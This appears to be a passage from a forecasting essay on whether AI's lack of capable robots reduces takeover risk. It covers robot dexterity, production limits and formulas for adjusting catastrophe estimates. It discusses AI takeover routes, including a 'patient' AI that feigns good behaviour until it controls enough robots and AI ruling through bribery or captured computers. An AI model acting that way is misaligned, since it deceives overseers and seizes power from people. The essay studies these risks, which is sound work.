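Rodney Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, first at MIT and then at Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of them to factories. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that deployed robots will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it, and he is confident of both points for the next ten years. He is less sure of his argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

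Many of his other reasons concern humanoids as products. Their batteries last minutes, they can't get up after a fall, and robots that walk on two legs are unsafe to stand beside. Lighter robots are less dangerous but can't carry much. He also points out that some chief executives promise that humanoids will spread into homes and industry many times faster than computers, mobile phones or the internet did.

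Brooks has a good forecasting record. Many readers found the dated predictions he made in 2018 gloomy, but they have turned out slightly too optimistic overall. Still, several of his reasons apply more to the market for home helpers than to takeover. For example, the risk of a robot falling on a customer would matter much less to an AI that had already decided to use force than to a company. An AI also wouldn't need robots shaped like people. Brooks expects useful robots to acquire wheels, extra arms and suction cups, and he says dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 while remaining far below human level.

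There is also evidence against Brooks's view of how robots learn. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of hard manual challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. He had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with vision alone, by having people steer the robot through each task hundreds of times and training a model on the recordings. However, its robots succeeded only about half the time across these challenges, according to Rivière and Denain, and the company did not show the key robot opening any other lock. These results show fast progress on demonstrations, but Brooks's prediction was about deployed machines.

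Even perfectly designed robots would take time to build in large numbers. Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They first looked at earlier shocks. During the Second World War, for instance, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

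They then looked for physical limits. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year, so current supply would cap output at about 500,000 humanoids a year even if all of them went into humanoids.

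If the shock came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Reaching those numbers at a more familiar pace of growth would take much longer. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks describes as very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid output would pass a million a year around 2038 and 10 million around 2045.

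Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. People who expect an *industrial explosion* think this omission is decisive. They argue that if robots can make parts, build factories and assemble more robots, each batch shortens the wait for the next, and many AI engineers could look for ways around every shortage. Denain and Rivière agree that this would compress their timelines, but only after the first waves of capable robots were at work. An AI that needed 100 million robots would wait ten years at a steady 10 million a year, but less than four if output doubled annually from that level.

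AI may also speed up the earlier step of making robots capable. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of robot-control programs that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Older models mostly interfered and made the results worse. The best current ones do almost as well as the program running alone, and they help with tasks it can't do by itself. The gain is modest, but progress in disembodied AI is starting to carry over to robots.

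More broadly, Brooks expects delay because technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, each needed more than fifty years of use at scale to do so. This is a strong argument against predictions that robots will soon do most of the world's manual work, but it is weaker against takeover, because an AI that controlled a few key industries would not have to wait for billions of customers to replace what they own. The AI would still need mines and power plants, which take years to build.

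Metaculus users give a 74% chance that, before 2030, someone will sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that learns new tasks from video. A robot could meet that description and still fail at most of the jobs people gave it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so this could happen while robots still struggled with physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the Panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039.

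The Panel's scenarios for 2030 include robots. A comment under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the slow-progress scenario assumes contested advances in household robotics. It cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism, who thinks a humanoid robot that can do general housework is about a decade away. If the comment is right, the catastrophe estimates for slow progress are an even worse guide to the risk in a world without capable robots.

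### How much risk a delay removes

If the risk of autonomous physical takeover is spread evenly from 2026 to 2100 and robots become good enough in 2040, the physical-reach version removes the risk from 14 of the 74 years, or about 19% of that risk. If half of the risk falls before 2040, it removes half. The table repeats the calculation for other dates when robots might become good enough. Its last column assumes that half of the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2040 and the other half evenly from 2040 to 2100.

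| Robots good enough in | Removed if risk is even | Removed if half falls before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 14% |
| 2035 | 12% | 32% |
| 2040 | 19% | 50% |
| 2050 | 32% | 58% |
| 2060 | 46% | 67% |

These percentages also depend on the end date. If the risk continued at the same rate until 2200, robots in 2040 would mean a reduction of only 8%.

If better robots are assumed to arrive in 2040, the timing of the risk matters most, and the forecasts described earlier give some evidence about it. A straight line between the AI experts' 2030 and 2050 medians in the 2022 tournament puts about 22% of the catastrophe risk they forecast for the century before 2040. The same method gives 17% for the superforecasters, and 27% and 30% for the Panel's experts under slow and rapid progress. All four figures are closer to the even spread than to the assumption that half the risk comes before 2040.

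Those forecasts cover every kind of AI catastrophe, and some forecasters may have placed the risk late because they expect robots late. But the Panel's dates for general intelligence also suggest that most of the risk comes late. If a takeover needs AI of roughly that level, and there is a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, about a quarter of the risk falls before 2040.

However, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. If dangerous AI arrives sooner than the Panel expects but robots don't, more of the risk falls in years when AI lacks adequate machines,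 so the physical-reach version removes more of it.

Better AI would probably speed up the development of robots, though, so the gap between the arrival of capable AI and adequate robots matters more than either date alone. Suppose AI becomes capable of attempting a takeover in 2035 and the risk is spread evenly from then to 2100. The objection removes about 5% of the risk if adequate robots follow three years later, and 38% if they take 25 years. A respondent to the February 2026 survey of safety leaders put the gap between office work and all work at one to three years, while Brooks's fifty-year rule suggests decades. Nobody has good evidence on how long the gap would be. Even a short gap could matter if takeover attempts came early. If half of the risk fell in the first five years after 2035, a three-year gap would remove 30% of the total.

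All of these figures assume that attempts blocked by a lack of robots never happen. A patient AI might instead behave well, help people build the robots, and act once it had enough of them. If half of the blocked attempts were only delayed in this way, the reduction for robots in 2040 would fall from 19% to about 9% under the even spread, and from 50% to 25% if half of the risk came before 2040. The share that was only delayed would depend on whether people used the extra years to find out what their AI systems were aiming at.

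## How far would a total risk estimate fall if the objection were accepted?

The arrival date of robots affects only the part of a total risk estimate that depends on them. To work out how far the embodiment objection should change her total, a forecaster needs to estimate the size of that part for each pathway and decide how strongly she believes the objection.

### The calculation

She multiplies each pathway's conditional share by its dependence fraction. Adding up these products gives the part of the whole risk that would vanish if the objection were true. She then scales that by her credence in the objection, which runs from 0 if she rejects it to 1 if she is certain of it, and subtracts the result:

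New total = R × (1 − a × Σ sᵢdᵢ)

Here R is the old total, a is her credence in the objection, sᵢ is the conditional share of pathway i, dᵢ is its dependence fraction, and Σ means the sum over all pathways. Suppose her total is 10%, one pathway has a share of a fifth and a dependence fraction of a half, and no other pathway depends on a body. The share times the dependence fraction is 0.1, so accepting the objection fully lowers her total to 9%, and a credence of one half lowers it to 9.5%.

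The fraction of takeovers in which robots appear can overstate the dependence fraction, because an AI without robots might succeed some other way. If robots appear in half of the takeovers a forecaster imagines, but in 40% of that half the AI could have succeeded through bribery or captured computers, the dependence fraction is 0.3, not 0.5.

When combining two versions of the objection, she should also apply the physical-reach version only to the risk that the motivation version leaves. Adding their effects could remove more risk than exists, since the motivation version might remove all of the takeover risk and the physical-reach version half of it, for a total of 150%. If she has 30% credence in the motivation version and 50% in the physical-reach version, and treats them as independent, she keeps 0.7 × 0.75, or about 53%, of her takeover risk.

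### Starting from 10%

In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, the two scenarios in which AI systems take control held about a third of the probability. If a forecaster adopts that share and fully accepts the physical-reach version, her 10% falls to:

- 9.7% with a dependence fraction of 0.1, which would be right if an AI could nearly always find people or networked machines to do the work
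- 8.3% with a dependence fraction of 0.5
- 6.7% with a dependence fraction of 1, which would be right if no takeover could succeed and last unless the AI had machines of its own

These dependence fractions are assumptions because no survey has measured them. That uncertainty accounts for the entire thirty-point spread between the lowest and highest answers, expressed as percentages of the starting figure.

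The three results also leave out the risk that the physical-reach version of the objection would remove from misuse and structural failure. If each of those pathways makes up a sixth of the total risk, and their dependence fractions are 0.2 and 0.3, they add about 0.08 to the sum. With a takeover fraction of 0.5, the total estimate then falls from 10% to 7.5% instead of 8.3%.

The takeover share is as open to dispute as the dependence fraction, so the table varies both, for a starting total of 10% and full acceptance:

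| Takeover's share of the risk | Dependence 0.1 | Dependence 0.25 | Dependence 0.5 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 9.8% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| One third | 9.7% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| One half | 9.5% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Three quarters | 9.3% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 2.5% |

Someone who expects most AI catastrophes to come from misuse or structural failure might put the share at a fifth. For extinction, the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project put the share from deliberate action by AI at roughly three quarters.

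The motivation version of the objection belongs in the right-hand column if it rules out an AI seeking power for goals people give it as well as for its own. It barely lowers the risk from the other pathways, where people supply the motive. Accepting it in full therefore leaves a total risk of 5% if takeover's share is a half, or 6.7% if it is a third. The higher figure has better support, because the half that the median respondent in 2020 gave to misaligned AI includes the easy-to-measure goals scenario, in which people supply the goals.

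The same problem affects the 2023 scenario tree, which gives the most direct answer of any source. Removing loss of control lowers its existential risk from 11.7% to 6.0%. But *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* defines that category as any case where people could not limit, redirect or stop an AI's actions. Several of its examples involve no bid for power, including AI-run companies that gradually squeeze people out and automated military systems that escalate a conflict by accident. It attributes less than 5 of the 11.7 points to power-seeking by misaligned AI, the scenario Carlsmith analysed. The motivation version of the objection should therefore leave more than 6.7%, so 6.0% is a lower bound.

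For the physical-reach version, the dependence fraction can be estimated from the tree. The tree assigns about a 63% chance of no recovery after a loss-of-control catastrophe but only about 35% after the others, on the reasoning that people who still control an AI can probably limit the damage. An AI with no machines of its own might leave people in a similar position, able to repair and rebuild. If loss-of-control catastrophes happened just as often but were only as hard to recover from as the rest, they would contribute 3.2 points instead of 5.7, and the total would fall from 11.7% to 9.2%. This corresponds to a dependence fraction of a little over 0.4. That fraction is a reasoned guess, because it borrows the 35% figure from the other catastrophes, and that figure varies between 20% and 55% across the tree's branches.

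### The intelligence version

The intelligence version would shrink takeover, structural failure and misuse all at once. The formula still works, but the answer now depends on a whole column of dependence fractions. The table uses the 2020 shares, rounded so that they add up to one, with three sets of assumed fractions:

| Pathway | Share | Cautious | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
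| Easy-to-measure goals | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Misuse | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| War and everything else | 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| New total, from 10% | | 5.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% |

Even in the cautious column, the intelligence version lowers the estimate more than the physical-reach version does with the same takeover share. But low credence in the intelligence version limits its effect. Someone who gives it a 5% chance of being right, given AI's recent progress, would lower their total risk estimate only from 10% to 9.7% using the middle column. Fully accepting the physical-reach version with a dependence fraction of 0.1 produces the same fall.

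The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project were 90% confident that AI would outdo people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, so they could give the intelligence version of the objection at most a 10% chance. Under the formula, a forecaster who agreed with them and started with a total risk estimate of 10% would subtract about 0.6 percentage points. She probably shouldn't subtract even that, because her total presumably already reflects the chance that AI never becomes so capable.

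### Doubts already counted

A forecaster's total risk estimate is a weighted average over the possibilities she takes seriously, which may already include the embodiment objection. Suppose her estimate is 10%, she gives the objection a 20% chance of being true, and she thinks it would halve the risk if true. Her 10% is then a weighted average of 11.1% if the objection is false and 5.6% if it is true (0.8 × 11.1 + 0.2 × 5.6 ≈ 10). If she became certain of the objection, her estimate should fall to 5.6%, not 5%.

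In symbols, with X for the sum of shares times dependence fractions and a₀ for the credence she already had:

New total = R × (1 − aX) ÷ (1 − a₀X)

The more credence a forecaster had already given the objection, the less her estimate falls when she fully accepts it. An estimate of 10% would fall to 6.7% if she had given the objection even odds, but only to 8.3% if she had given it 80%. If she had given it 20% and then decided that it was false, she should raise her estimate from 10% to 11.1%, an increase that people who dismiss the objection seldom mention.

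Rosenberg and colleagues used the same arithmetic to show how much the best forecasting questions could change a typical concerned participant's mind. In their example, someone who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.1%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7% so that the two outcomes, weighted by probability, average 25%. Nobody in that project did this exercise for the embodiment objection, but the arithmetic shows that a person's estimate can fall a long way only if they currently think the event that would lower it is unlikely.

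The hard part is finding out a forecaster's earlier credence, since most people never write one down. Some sceptics in the 2023 project raised the doubt openly, but others may have built it in without naming it. A commenter on the institute's summary of the project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, suggested that sceptics can base their case on things that have never happened, such as fully automated, self-sustaining supply chains. Anyone who starts from that record has already lowered their risk estimate for AI's lack of physical reach, even if they never thought about it explicitly.

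The adjustment matters most for the people who find the objection most convincing. The median sceptic's estimate is 0.12%. If a third of that comes from deliberate action by AI and the dependence fraction is 0.5, the uncorrected formula would cut the estimate to 0.10%. But if the sceptic already gave the physical-reach version 80% credence, the corrected figure is about 0.115%, a negligible change.

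### Other causes remain

The formula also overstates how far the total would fall, because it subtracts a pathway's entire share even though some of those futures would still end in catastrophe by another route. For example, in some futures where an AI seizes control in 2050, an engineered pandemic would have struck in 2070 if the takeover hadn't happened.

Statisticians who study causes of death call this the problem of competing risks. They work with the hazard, the underlying rate at which each cause tends to strike, instead of the final tally of which cause got there first. If the objection removes a fraction x of the combined hazard, and the causes are independent and keep the same proportions over time, then:

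New total = 1 − (1 − R)^(1 − x)

Removing half of the hazard lowers a 10% estimate to 5.1%, so the simple formula, which gives 5%, is good enough at that level. A 50% estimate falls to 29.3%, well above the formula's 25%, because many of the futures that avoid one disaster run into another. The median estimate among leaders of existential-risk organisations surveyed in February 2026 was 25%, which would fall to 13.4%. An estimate of 90% would fall to 68%.

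The order of events also matters. Suppose a forecaster puts total risk at 50% and attributes half of it to takeover. If takeover would always come before any other catastrophe, removing it leaves 33%, because other catastrophes could then occur in the futures that takeover would have ended. If takeover would always come last, removing it leaves 25%, because no other catastrophe would have followed it. A mix of the two orders gives a figure in between, such as the 29.3%.

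The total falls even less if the risks cluster in the same futures. Suppose a 10% total comes entirely from the one future in five in which companies and countries race recklessly, where the risk is 50%. Removing half of the hazard leaves 29.3% in that future, or 5.9% overall, compared with 5.1% if the risk is spread evenly across futures. The scenario tree assumes that fierce competition and fast progress make loss of control more likely, and it suggests that other AI catastrophes might well become more likely in the same conditions. Similarly, a declared war between major powers by 2030 would raise the median estimate of the concerned participants in the 2023 project from 25% to 40%.

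Neither correction is large for a forecaster who puts total risk at 10% and had never considered the objection. For someone at 50% who had already thought about it a good deal, the two corrections together could cancel a substantial part of the reduction that the simple formula gives.

### Why shares from different studies cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average the available estimates of takeover's share and use the result. The estimates describe different events:

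| Source | What has happened | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | An existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently | About 33% |
| Scenario tree, all catastrophes | More than 10% of people have died, in a world that developed AGI by 2070 | 35% (any loss of control) |
| Scenario tree, existential only | As above, and humanity is unlikely to recover within 1,000 years | 49% (any loss of control) |
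| 2023 project, concerned group | Humanity is extinct by 2100 | About 77% (deliberate action by AI) |
| 2023 project, sceptics | Humanity is extinct by 2100 | About 33% (deliberate action by AI) |

Takeover's average share is about 45%, but that isn't its share in any event that anyone considered, because the average combines catastrophes that leave nine-tenths of humanity alive with human extinction.

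The categories also overlap. For example, a power-seeking AI might flood the public with lies until trust collapses and the confusion ends in nuclear war. The scenario tree describes such mixtures as likely and puts them under loss of control, but someone answering the 2020 survey could just as reasonably have put the same scenario under war. Adding the tree's estimate for loss of control to the survey's estimate for war would then count it twice, and adding the survey's estimate for loss of control to the tree's estimate for war could leave it out.

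A reader who commented on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* asked him to give a figure for all AI risk alongside his figure for power-seeking, because estimates of particular risks can be sensitive to where the estimator draws the lines. What an estimate covers also affects how far it falls if the objection is accepted. Carlsmith's original 5% covers only power-seeking AI, so takeover's share of it is 100%, and a dependence fraction of 0.5 halves it to 2.5%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a median of 5%, but for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in general. If takeover accounts for a third of that risk, the same dependence fraction lowers their estimate only to 4.2%.

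Even studies with the same threshold for catastrophe can disagree widely about severity. The Metaculus forecasters whose predictions were used in the scenario tree gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by at least 95%. In the 2022 tournament, extinction made up only about a fifth to a quarter of the catastrophe risk. Some of the difference arises because losing 95% of people is less extreme than losing nearly everyone, but the two groups were also mostly different people with different ideas of what an AI catastrophe would be. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the Metaculus figure gives a 6.8% chance of losing at least 95% of people, and the tournament figures give about a 2% to 2.5% chance of extinction.

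A study can avoid some of these problems by asking each person for both numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2026 panel to estimate AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It calculated the ratio for each respondent and reported the median ratio, instead of dividing one group median by another. Its forecasters still disagreed about what the ratio meant, and those who gave AI a small share also saw pandemics and wars that don't involve AI as large risks.

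Nobody has collected takeover's share and its dependence fraction from the same people in that way. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest by asking participants to estimate the risk after each of many separate events, but they did not ask how the events relate to one another. The institute says in its project summary that it doesn't know how people would update if several of the events happened together. The best a reader can do is take a total and its shares from the same study, apply a stated dependence fraction, and report the result as that group's answer.

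### When the question is extinction

Doing that with the concerned participants' estimates lowers the total much more than using the 2020 shares did. Their extinction estimates add up to 15.5%, of which 12 points are for deliberate action by AI. The physical-reach version with a dependence fraction of 0.5 would remove 6 points and leave 9.5%. The motivation version would remove all 12 and leave 3.5%. The sceptics' total of 0.06% would fall to 0.05% and 0.04% respectively.

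Both takeover's share and the dependence fraction are higher for extinction than for catastrophe. Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research imply about a 25% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction, or roughly 10% if AIs could never expand their industry without people. In a hypothetical set of 300 AI catastrophes, 100 are takeovers, and we assume that 5% of the other 200 end in extinction. At the 25% rate, takeovers cause 25 extinctions and the other catastrophes cause 10.

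| If this is true | Catastrophes | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is false | 300 | 35 |
| AI cannot run an industry without people | 300 | 20 |
| The same, and half of the takeovers fail | 250 | 15 |
| No takeovers happen at all | 200 | 10 |

Takeover accounts for a third of the catastrophes but 71% of the extinctions. In the second row, the objection removes 43% of the extinctions and none of the catastrophes. By the third row, it has removed 57% of the extinctions and 17% of the catastrophes. A forecaster who fully accepted the physical-reach version could cut her estimate of extinction by more than half while lowering her estimate of catastrophe much less.

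Because the illustration breaks the rule against mixing studies, only the direction of its result deserves much confidence, and even that depends on the assumption that 5% of other catastrophes end in extinction. If a quarter of them did, takeover would cause a third of extinctions as well as a third of catastrophes, and the second row would remove only 20% of extinctions. The RAND team's judgements support the low figure for nuclear war but not for engineered disease. The view of Greenblatt's more pessimistic commenter would instead raise takeover's share. If three-quarters of takeovers ended in extinction, takeover would account for 88% of all extinctions.

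If accepting the objection halved both groups' extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate would fall to 1.5% and the superforecasters' to 0.19%. The experts' estimate would still be about eight times the superforecasters', so the halving would not settle the argument between optimists and pessimists.

If the estimate covers any permanent loss of people's power to decide their own future, whether or not anyone dies, takeover's share of the risk is probably high. But the dependence fraction is lower, because many of those takeovers would rely on money, software and loyal officials. With a share of three-quarters and a dependence fraction of 0.1, accepting the objection lowers a 10% estimate only to 9.3%. If the estimate covers smaller disasters, such as those causing $100 billion of damage, both numbers are small and the objection hardly matters.

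### What would make the fall large or small

Someone who expects a large fall can point to the estimates of the people who worry most. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen to the risk if, by 2030, researchers had a theoretical solution to the problem of giving AI the goals people intend, one that most careful thinkers agreed should work. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, which suggests that pathways other than misaligned AI add little to this group's estimates. Such a solution would resemble the motivation version of the objection, since either would mean that powerful AI does not turn against people.

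That answer probably overstates the case somewhat, because the concerned side would have chosen the judges, and a world that had solved the problem by 2030 would presumably be handling AI well in other respects too. The sceptics, asked the same question, would not have changed their estimate at all, either because they thought what danger there was lay elsewhere or because they did not have enough trust in theoretical solutions.

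If the same people accepted the physical-reach version of the objection, their estimates could fall much less, because the size of the fall would then depend on whether AI can get others to do its physical work. If hired people and networked machines are nearly always good enough, the dependence fraction is about 0.1, and a total risk estimate of 10% would fall by no more than one percentage point for any plausible takeover share.

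The dependence fraction includes both takeovers that could not be won without machines the AI controls and takeovers that could be won without them but would not last. Suppose that 10% of takeovers fall into the first group, and that half of the remainder would succeed but later collapse because human enforcers and workers refused to continue. The dependence fraction is then 0.1 plus half of 0.9, or 0.55. Raising the first figure to 20% increases it only to 0.6. With the first figure kept at 10%, raising the second from a half to nine-tenths increases the fraction to 0.91, while assuming that human enforcers could be kept loyal indefinitely reduces it to 0.1. So a forecaster's view of whether an AI could rule through people for generations matters more than her view of whether it could seize power through them.

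The formula uses only the product of takeover's share and the dependence fraction, so a share of three-quarters with a fraction of 0.2 gives the same fall as a share of 0.3 with a fraction of 0.5. Published shares differ by a little over a factor of two, from about a third to about three-quarters, and the choice of target explains a good part of the difference. Defensible dependence fractions for the physical-reach version vary much more, from about 0.1 to nearly 1. The dependence fraction is therefore the input most worth arguing about, but there are no surveys of it.
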